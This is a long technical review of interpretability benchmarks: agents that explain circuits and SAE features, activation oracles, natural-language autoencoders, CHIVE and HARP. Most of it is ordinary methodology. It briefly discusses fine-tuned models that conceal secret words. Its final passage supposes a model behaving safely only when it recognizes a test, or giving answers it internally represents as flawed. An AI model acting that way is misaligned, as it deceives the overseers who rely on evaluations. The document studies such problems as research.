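One published run covers head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover in the indirect object circuit. In the starting measurements, the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything, with 0.87 of its attention on "Ryan" when Kenneth was the giver. The agent proposed, among other things, that the head attends to recipients, to whoever isn't acting, or to a name at a fixed position. To distinguish between these hypotheses, the agent changed the verb ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person.

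The one-pass system gets results from the same tools on ten of the 20 prompts. For patching, a program picks ten counterfactual prompts at random from the task's dataset. Claude Opus 4.1 reads all the results and writes one description. The agent has more data, more calls to the model, and the freedom to choose its experiments, any of which could explain a higher score.

### Six published circuits

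Haklay and colleagues tested both systems on six circuits that people had already explained. The last column of the table is calculated from the published groups.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than (completing year ranges) | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
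| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colors of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Tracking which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

GPT-5, acting as the judge, matched each description to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. The score was the share of components it matched to the right group. The researchers scored the descriptions of whole groups in a similar way. They also measured how well the systems' groups agreed with the experts' groups, without a judge.

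The agent made 6,382 tool calls over three runs per task, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. It did about as well as the one-pass system, and neither consistently matched the experts.

Very simple methods can score high on some of these tasks. A system that gave every head in the box-tracking circuit the description of the largest group would get 63% of them right. In the greater-than circuit, the experts' two groups are the heads and the MLP layers, so anyone who knew which components were heads could reproduce the groups perfectly without running an experiment.

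### Scoring groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a score that doesn't depend on the experts' answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

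d = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far a swap shifts the model's next-token probabilities. They ran the swaps on 40 prompts per task and then gave each grouping a silhouette score, which is the average over heads of

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

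Random groups are the floor, and the experts' groups are the ceiling. The greater-than task is missing because its heads all belong to one group.

| Task | Random groups | One pass | Agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Colors of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
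| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.13 | 0.17 |

On average across the five tasks, the agent covers about 63% of the distance from random groups to the experts' groups, and the one-pass system covers 57%. The agent leads on both versions of the indirect object task, by 0.11 and 0.07, but scores varied by about as much from run to run. The one-pass system leads on the other three tasks. On the box-tracking task, its lead of 0.04 is twice the variation between runs.

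The systems can score higher than the experts' groups. On the acronym task, each system's best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts, although the best score out of 15 groupings is partly luck. The swap score also measures something different from agreement with the experts. Across runs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.74 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, but 0.03 for the same task in Pythia.

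### Answers from memory

A tie between the two systems means less if both can recall the answer. Without access to GPT-2 small, Claude Opus 4.1 described the indirect object circuit from memory and assigned 16 of the 18 heads to the right role, which is a strong baseline. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

This kind of recall is easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. One exception was the one-pass system's label for head 9 in layer 9, "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly, even though the model behind both could recite most of those roles.

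Informed guessing is harder to rule out. When the researchers asked Claude about the box-tracking circuit, it answered that it didn't know the published findings. It then described how such a circuit would have to work: link each object to its box, find the box in the question, and copy its object to the end. This was close to what the experts had found. Only a few behaviors have well-studied circuits, and the explanations of those circuits resemble one another.

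To test whether the systems used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They shuffled the values in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled.

Both systems' accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. If they had relied on memory alone, their accuracy should have stayed level at every noise level.

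The systems' resistance to moderate noise has an innocent explanation. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary". With α = 0.7, "Mary" keeps about 0.24 and a random token gets about 0.56. If the shuffle differs between prompts, the false peak falls on different tokens while "Mary" gets some extra attention each time, so the pattern is still visible over ten prompts. With α = 0.9, "Mary" keeps only 0.08.

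The test doesn't show that the systems would have found the answer without knowing it. The agent's instructions were to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that knew the circuit and followed these instructions would also do worse when the results were nonsense. Testing on circuits without published explanations avoids this problem.

### What the final answer leaves out

Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing final answers undervalues the agent, because two researchers can reach the same conclusion in very different ways. Only the agent tested whether its hypotheses held on new kinds of prompts. They consider this testing a key advantage over the one-pass system, but their scores do not measure it.

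After its experiments on head 9 in layer 9, the agent reported that the head responds to people's names but not to companies, a detail missing from the experts' description. It also concluded that the head carries positional information rather than the identity of a name, which conflicts with the evidence from Wang and colleagues that name movers copy names. The judge only picks the closest expert description, so it can't reward the extra detail or penalize the doubtful claim.

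A better investigation should lead to better predictions, which researchers can test. If the agent is right about companies, its description should predict the head's activity on a sentence about a company and its client better than the one-pass description does. Detection scoring already tests descriptions of SAE features this way, but Haklay and colleagues did not apply it to heads.

Grading against the experts' answers also limits how well a careful investigation can score. According to the published explanation of the box-tracking circuit, 40 heads fetch the right object. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples and found that only 12 attended most to the right object at least half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. Both the agent and the one-pass system had described several of these heads differently from the experts, which lowered their scores.

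### Circuits without a published explanation

AgenticInterpBench, which Khan and colleagues released in June 2026, makes recall much less likely. Its 84 circuits come from InterpBench, where researchers train small transformers to follow known programs, so the role of each component follows from the program. Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two indirect object circuits because models may remember them.

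In one task, the network outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input (c, x, a) gives (0, 1/2, 1/3). The agent gets five such examples and a list of the circuit's components. It has to assign each component one of five role tags, describe what the component does, and work out the overall task.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, begins by writing code to observe a component. In the "x" task, it found that the first MLP layer's output differed by 2.65 between "x" and other tokens, but by at most 0.07 among the other tokens. It hypothesized that the layer detects "x". To test this, it replaced the layer's output for an "x" with the output for a different token, and the network's answer changed almost exactly as if the token had changed. If a test refutes a hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in all. It sees the list of role tags only at the end.

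The researchers also ran HyVE without the testing stage, so its first hypothesis went directly into the final explanation. This version is close to a one-pass system, although the agent still chooses what to observe. Two language models graded the task descriptions, which counted as correct only if both models accepted them.

| Model behind HyVE | Role tags, full | Role tags, no testing | Task description, full | Task description, no testing |
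|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 73% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 68% | 25% | 24% |

Testing helped two of the four models considerably. Gemini's share of correct task descriptions rose by 14 points, and its repeated runs on a subset of the benchmark varied by about one point. Claude's 10-point gain is less certain because its repeated runs varied by about five points. GPT-5.4 and Qwen gained little.

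The role-tag scores are less impressive when compared with simple guessing. Khan and colleagues don't report a guessing baseline, but their tag counts are enough to calculate one. The most common tag, "mapper", applies to 72 of the 163 components, so giving it to everything scores 44%. In this taxonomy, attention heads can only be aggregators or routers, and MLP layers can only be mappers, combiners or indicators. Guessing the most common tag for each type of component scores (72 + 32) / 163, or 64%, without looking at any activations. Qwen's 67% is only about 3 points higher, and the best score, 79%, closes less than half the gap between 64% and 100%.

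Khan and colleagues did not test a baseline that gets only the input-output examples. This baseline matters most for the task descriptions, since a capable model may guess a simple program from five examples. HyVE is even instructed to trust the examples over its findings about the components if the two conflict. The comparison of HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, suggests that the examples are informative. On 31 of the tasks, Claude Code matched HyVE's accuracy on task descriptions, although it intervened on the network in only 15 of them and in four inferred the task without loading the network.

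Claude Code did worse than HyVE on role tags and component descriptions, so more testing may still have helped with those. But most circuits in the benchmark have only one or two components, so the overall task is strong evidence of what each one does. The examples-only baseline should therefore also assign role tags.

An agent that can't carry out its experiments has little advantage over a single pass, and the agents failed mostly at testing their hypotheses. In a manual check of 17 components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% of Claude's.

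### Searching for a feature

Agents can also search for a feature instead of explaining one they are given. In each of the 20 tasks in *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or earnings reports, and a 131,072-feature SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The agent writes its own texts, looks up the features those texts activate most, compares candidates and submits one feature.

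The overall score is the average of three parts:

- **Rank** compares how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept with how prominent the expert's chosen feature is: 100 · 2rₑ / (r + rₑ), where r and rₑ are the average positions of the submitted feature and the expert's feature when all features are ordered by activation. Matching the expert gives 100.
- **Activation** is 100 · (2 AUC − 1), or 0 if that is negative, where the AUC measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including confusable ones.
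- **Steering** measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's answers when researchers add the feature's direction. They subtract the rating for unmodified answers or for answers steered in a random direction of equal length, whichever is higher.

The table shows the expert and six of the ten agents, with averages over three runs.

| System | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering | Candidate tests per task |
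|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | not applicable |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 5.2 |

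The expert's score is a generous upper bound because most of the expert features were chosen using the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw. Small differences in position can also lower the rank score sharply. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's. Sol's feature had an average position of 643rd, in the top 0.5% of the dictionary, but the expert's averaged 13th. Sol therefore got a rank score of 4 and an overall score of 64, against the expert's 95. These two factors don't explain the gap in average steering scores as easily.

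The random direction is only a control for steering, so it doesn't show how well a simple search would do. The obvious baseline is to write some texts about the concept and some similar texts without it, rank all the features by the difference in average activation, and submit the top one. Tan and colleagues compare the agents with the expert and with each other, but their main results don't include such a ranking. Without it, we can't tell from a score of 65.82 whether any of the agents' later decisions were useful.

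Running more experiments didn't reliably improve the result. Kimi K3 scored highest with few tests, while Gemini 3.8 Flash ran four times as many and came sixth. Claude Opus 5 directly tested the expert's feature in 52 of its 60 investigations, compared with 33 for Claude Sonnet 5, although neither model knew which feature the expert had chosen. The two models submitted that feature about equally often, and their overall scores were almost the same. In 27 investigations, Opus tested the expert's feature and then chose a different one.

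Some failures came from misreading clear results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, a sensible control, but submitted a feature that activated more on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Ranking features by how much more they activated on Portuguese than on English would have rejected this one.

A ranking might not be enough to pick a single feature. InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, finds its candidates with a statistical ranking. For Romance languages, this step returned 2,453 features that separated the prompts, and a language model then screened them and kept 18. On a small transformer trained on Python code, the same statistics recovered two of four neurons that researchers had identified by hand.

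### Refined descriptions against one-shot descriptions

InterpAgent gives the most direct evidence that further rounds of testing improve feature descriptions. A language model describes an SAE feature once from its top examples, then revises the description up to four times. In each round it writes texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature, runs them, and looks for where the description is weakest. The researchers then rank the original and revised descriptions on seven measures, including detection scoring and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts.

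A revised description scored highest for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These percentages alone don't show that the loop helps, because each original description is compared with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and their scores were independent, a revision would score highest 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are close to this figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. In the largest run, with 1,500 features, GPT-4o mini's original description scored highest 39% of the time, more than twice as often as any single revision.

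But the revisions often resemble one another. If they were practically identical and no better than the original, a revision would win only about half the time. The win rate expected if revising didn't help is therefore somewhere between 50% and 80%, and it's impossible to tell from the win rates alone how much the loop helped. The agent also revises its descriptions to improve on the same seven measures that decide the winner. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new texts, or let the one-pass system write five descriptions and submit the best.

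For each feature, the loop with GPT-4o mini used 13 calls instead of one and cost 34 times as much, though still less than a cent. GPT-4o costs about 17 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini at the prices the researchers list. A single description from GPT-4o would therefore cost about half as much as the loop with GPT-4o mini, and would be a useful baseline.

The benefit of running experiments is clearer in individual cases. The one-pass description of a Gemma-2 feature was expressions of knowledge, particularly in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Texts written to fit that description activated the feature no more than control texts did. The revised description added that the language had to be informal French, and texts written to fit it activated the feature far more than the controls. The top examples fit both descriptions, but the new texts showed that the first was wrong.

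### When choosing the next experiment helps

Autonomy is most useful when the result of one experiment determines which experiment would be informative next. Khan and colleagues describe an example from a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first hypothesized that head 1 in layer 16 was a main carrier of the third number, but removing the head had no effect on accuracy. HyVE then hypothesized that the head was a backup and removed it together with two other heads that carry the same number. Accuracy fell sharply. In the researchers' own measurements, with the other two heads already removed, removing this one lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%.

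A fixed batch of single-head ablations can't reveal this role. Testing every group of three would take 120 experiments for the circuit's ten components and about 487,000 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. HyVE used the first failed prediction to choose which group to test.

The model still has to interpret the results correctly. On the same ten components, human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions fully correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini had the best task descriptions on the main benchmark, but on this circuit it often mistook logit lens readings that matched the answer for evidence that a component caused that answer. The size of the benefit is unknown because no one-pass system was run on this circuit.

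Searches for features can also depend on a well-chosen counterexample. While looking for a feature for cats in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 found one that activated strongly on a sentence about a sleeping cat. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which contain words that random control texts would rarely include. The feature activated on both, and more strongly on the first than on the sentence about the sleeping cat, so it was detecting the letters "cat". Opus rejected it and chose the expert's feature.

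The name mover head in GPT-2 small is different because the agent's starting data included the head's attention pattern and logit lens readings, which already showed it promoting the name of the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent first hypothesized that the head identifies recipients, and this was still its main conclusion after all its experiments. A one-pass system with the same measurements could reach that conclusion too, which helps explain the tie on published circuits.

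Results on FIND, the older benchmark of functions with known descriptions, suggest combining the two approaches. MIT CSAIL reported that agents described these functions better than earlier methods did but still failed on almost half of them. The agents were considerably more accurate when researchers gave them relevant inputs to start from, much like the fixed batch that a one-pass system receives.

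## Reading the text instead of the activations

An agent that runs experiments on a network still has to turn lists of numbers into words. In several newer tools, a language model does this directly by taking an activation as input and describing it or answering a question about it. The obvious baseline is a language model that reads the text the activation came from. This baseline needs no access to the network, and in published comparisons it has been hard to beat when the text contains enough information to work out the answer.

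### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study, the target. They run the target on some text and record its activations at one layer. The oracle then gets a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", along with one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

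h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the existing one, so activations from different layers and differences between two activations are all added at the same strength.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. About 64,000 are questions about the target's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about labeled texts, and in the other 600,000 the oracle must produce the words just before or after the recorded tokens. Training takes about 10 hours on one high-end GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model.

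The largest group of examples rewards the oracle for recovering text. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that an oracle with activations for a whole passage could answer many of the yes-or-no questions by reconstructing the passage, so they used mostly single activations for those questions.

In one informal test, asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well as the oracle at finding errors. Qwen3-8B had described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of those were wrong.

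### Describing an activation freely

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error,

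‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so both models are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

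An NLA therefore starts out as a summarizer of the preceding text. Its training objective doesn't distinguish between information in the target's input and information the target computed from it, since both help reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five of their accuracy tests. They use those tests to compare stages of training, not to show that NLAs are better than reading the text.

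NLA descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighboring tokens.

Some of the evidence for NLAs comes from interventions, which a reader of the text can't perform. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description's rabbit theme to a mouse theme, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the target's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. But the added vector depends only on the two texts, and a person who guessed "rabbit" from the first line could have written both.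 The result therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the target, but it's weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the plan from the activation.

### Text that already contains enough

Information is privileged if someone can get it from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing models provide privileged information, using six sets of questions from earlier evaluations on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For example, the target model reads text that mentions a country, and the describing model gets the target's activations and a question about that country's currency.

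Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the forerunner of activation oracles, trains the model that describes activations on questions about them. The baseline gives the same language model the original text and the question but no activations.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
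| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Patchscopes scored lowest even though it produced one answer per layer and was marked correct if any of them was right. The text-only model did well because the text names the country and the model can recall that country's currency from training. A describer can answer the same way if it can identify the country from the activations.

To check whether the activations preserve enough of the text to answer the questions, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text and averaged 64% across the six sets, the same as LIT. Scores on these questions therefore can't rule out that LIT works by reconstructing the text, though they don't prove that it does.

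### Facts that only the target knows

A better test uses facts that are missing from both the text and the describer's knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, including facts such as each person's country and favorite food. They then tried to recover these facts from the model's activations.

In the first version, the facts fitted the names, so someone with an Egyptian name might come from Egypt. LIT got the country right 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline, but its answers came mostly from the names rather than the activations. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and retrained the target on them, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

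In the third version, both the people and the facts were made up, and every method scored zero on all six questions. This test is harsh because the describer has to produce invented words it has never seen. So the researchers then taught the describer the invented facts too, using a larger set of people and at most ten possible answers per question. They also tried the reverse, teaching the facts only to the describer.

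| Who learned the invented facts | LIT's accuracy across six questions |
|---|---|
| Target only | 0% |
| Target and describer | 15% to 33%, average 24% |
| Describer only | 12% to 45%, average 27% |

The describer did no better when the target knew the facts than when it didn't. Guessing among ten or fewer answers would score at least 10%, so the last two rows don't show that the describer remembered each person. But they aren't evidence that it used the target's knowledge either.

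One explanation is that the activations contained little of this knowledge. A linear probe trained on the target's activations with the right answers scored only 18% to 38%. Karvonen and colleagues found similar fragility in their own version of the shuffled test. Their fine-tuned models answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

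Their oracles did somewhat better than LIT. The oracles had learned only from the original model's activations, so they didn't know the facts, and the target's prompt contained only a name. Accuracy on the open-weight models averaged about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle. It was 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the amount of training made no clear difference.

This suggests oracles can read some knowledge from activations. But part of the gain from 5% to 14% may come from learning to answer in the right form, which an untrained oracle often fails to do. A stricter control would be to give the trained oracle activations from the original model, which never learned the facts, and subtract that score.

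### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Factual questions are a narrow test of an explanation. If an explanation identifies why a model did something, it should also help predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026), a later study with the same first author, introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a test based on this idea.

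CHIVE starts with real conversations between users and chatbots, plus a small share of tool-use transcripts. A target model answers each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior in the answers. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9. Opus then ran 10 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers. When it renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, down from 26.

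Each experiment can become a yes-or-no claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discard results in between. With 30 answers per batch, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 13 points, so an edit with no effect would almost never produce a 50-point change by chance.

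The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that Opus selected for testing. Karvonen and colleagues kept only claims with a concrete mechanism, a single edited factor and a result that another agent reproduced by repeating the edit. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

The predictor agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original transcript and the claim and gives a probability that the claim is true. This is the transcript-only baseline. Three other versions can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations:

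- **Activation oracle:** the agent picks a part of the transcript and asks a question about it.
- **NLA:** the agent picks up to 32 tokens per call and gets a description of the activation at each.
- **SAE:** the agent picks up to 32 tokens per call and gets the 15 most active features at each, with their automatic descriptions.

None of the agents may edit the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment they are supposed to predict.

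The table shows the results for Gemma. AUROC is another name for AUC. The accuracies for the oracle and the SAE, and all the overall accuracies, are approximate because they were calculated from the published rates at which each tool changed the baseline's answers.

| Predictor | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims | Overall accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 73% | 74% | 73% | 0.814 |
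| With activation oracle | 69% | 76% | 73% | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 63% | 81% | 72% | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 66% | 77% | 72% | 0.812 |

No tool improved predictions over the transcript alone for either Gemma or Qwen. The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 was the predictor. Two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse: its AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.746 with the SAE and to 0.654 with the NLA.

Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to find a setting where the tools helped. They varied the number of calls and tokens, and the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings overnight. For short transcripts, they gave the agent the NLA's description of every token so it couldn't miss the important ones, but this didn't help either.

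The tools might have had little room to improve on the baseline, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The best achievable score is unknown. Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model were trained on tens of thousands of claims about their own behavior, and both scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus reading the transcript. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other's behavior as well as their own, so neither showed any sign of using inside knowledge about itself.

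### What the tool outputs left out

The tools changed the agent's answers, mostly by pushing it toward predicting that an edit would have no effect. This made its predictions worse on true claims and better on false ones. AUROC barely moved because it depends only on how the agent ranks the claims, and lowering every probability by a similar amount doesn't change the ranking much.

The likely reason for the push is that the outputs usually described both the prompt feature and the behavior in a claim, but seldom said that the feature caused the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model judge to look for explicit causal statements in the NLA descriptions that the agent had requested. The judge found one for only three of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. When it read the descriptions of every token in the transcripts, the figure rose to 1.2%.

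Weaker clues were common. A judge that wasn't given the right answers found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The clues alone predicted the answers with an AUROC of 0.60. On the same claims, the transcript-only agent scored 0.77, and adding the clues raised its score by 0.001. The clues were informative, but the agent could already get nearly all of that information from the transcript.

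In an earlier run, the NLA helped with a question about decompiled code. Gemma had wrongly said that a piece of notation prevented compiler optimizations. The claim, which turned out to be true, was that Gemma would say the same about the notation without the surrounding code. The transcript-only agent gave this a probability of 0.25. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning compiler optimization and never the decompiler, which suggested a memorized association, and the agent raised its estimate to 0.72.

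In another case, Gemma looked up goals for the streamer "xqc" although the user hadn't named anyone. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated tool, and changing that value stopped the behavior. The transcript-only agent leaned toward the right answer, at 0.56. With the NLA's descriptions, which mentioned lists of famous streamers, the agent dropped to 0.32.

A commenter on the researchers' post about *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* suggested another reason. Many of the behaviors may come from simple correlations in the training data, such as the tendency of lists of TV shows to start with the best one. If so, there may be little reasoning in the activations for a tool to detect.

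### Searching a store of activations

CHIVE compares the tools with reading the target's own text. Another simple method is to look up other texts that produce similar activations. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether SAEs and activation oracles find anything that such a search would miss. Their system, HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around its token. An agent running on GPT-4o mini can search these activations but doesn't see the text that produced the one it has to explain.

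To list the concepts in an activation a, the agent retrieves the closest stored activations and looks for a shared theme in their texts. It averages the ones that fit the theme and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. It then removes that direction,

a′ = a − (a·u)u,

and searches again with a′. If a passage is mainly about music and partly about law, the first search should return music texts and the second should return legal ones.

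On this task, HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of each passage's content as its rivals, according to a language model judge. The other tasks were detecting ten concepts from AxBench, steering toward those concepts, and uncovering what fine-tuned models conceal. The last task used 20 models that give hints about a secret word and two that assume the user is male or female. All the tasks used Gemma-2-9B.

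| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE | Searches HARP made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, all negatives (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 | None |
| Detection, hard negatives only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 | None |
| Steering (0 to 2) | 0.20 | not applicable | 0.02 | None |
| Secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% | One |
| User's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% | None |

The last column comes from the instructions that Balasubramanian and Feizi gave the agent. For detection and gender, the agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, runs them through the model, and takes the difference in mean activations. This difference is a direction, which is all that steering needs. These results support the difference-in-means baseline but provide no evidence about retrieval.

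To identify the secret word, the agent runs a single search and guesses from the ten texts it finds. Retrieval explains its score, since the agent makes no further decisions. The models all got the same ten prompts, such as "Hint me", so the prompts couldn't reveal the word, and the activations must have contained information about it. The comparison lacks a baseline that guesses the word from the models' answers, which may contain clues because the models were trained to give hints.

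Balasubramanian and Feizi take the result as direct evidence that the oracle's advantage on this task comes mostly from retrieval. But similar scores show only that retrieval can do the task, and the oracle may do it another way. The seven-point gap is also uncertain, because each method made only 200 guesses.

Only the first task used both repeated searches and an agent. A system that searched once and gave the results to the same language model could separate their contributions. The oracle could also have been used in the same loop, since it accepts any vector. An agent could ask it for the main concept, remove that concept from the vector and ask again. Instead, the oracle had to name five concepts at once, and between a quarter and a third of its later answers repeated earlier ones. An even simpler method would be to have a language model read the passage and list its topics, without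 using any activations.

The rivals weren't tuned equally well:

- **The SAE's features:** in the detection test, the SAE used the feature whose automatic description named the concept. AxBench had already shown that choosing features with labeled examples works much better. HARP's 25 sentence pairs could have served to choose a better feature.
- **The SAE's steering:** only one of the ten concepts scored above zero at any strength. SAE features steered much better than this in AxBench, so the set-up or the small sample of concepts may be responsible.
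- **The oracle's input:** in the detection test, the oracle got one average over all tokens, while HARP took the highest score of any token. A concept that appears briefly can disappear in an average.
- **The oracle's layer:** the experiments used a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model because the SAE worked well there. In the original study, Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles did worse at that depth than halfway through on secret-keeping tests.
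- **HARP's documents:** the first version of the store worked badly on summaries of US bills, so the researchers added legal documents. None came from the test set, and adding documents is a real advantage of retrieval, but only HARP was adjusted after a poor result.

The oracle's 80% is also much higher than its score in the original study, where it found the secret word 21% of the time. That study used different prompts and gave the oracle activations for the whole prompt, although a single activation worked better for this task. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a single activation and accepted related words, such as "music" for "song". A pipeline that beat 21% could still do worse than the same oracle with a better choice of token and more lenient scoring.

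### Behavior that nobody can test

CHIVE gets its answers by editing prompts, so every cause it tests is something in the prompt that a person can change. In a note added to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers argues that this favors methods that look only at inputs and outputs. The way claims are chosen may add to this advantage, because Opus generates possible causes from the transcripts, and a cause that only the activations would suggest never becomes a claim.

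The researcher still considers the test fair, since it's often unclear which part of a long prompt mattered, and sees the result as a reason to trust the tools less. But the case for reading activations is strongest where researchers can't test the behavior. A model might avoid causing harm only because it recognizes a safety test, and it's very hard to build a realistic test in which a model could seriously hurt someone. Or a model might give an answer that it represents as flawed, when the flaw is too subtle for people to notice.

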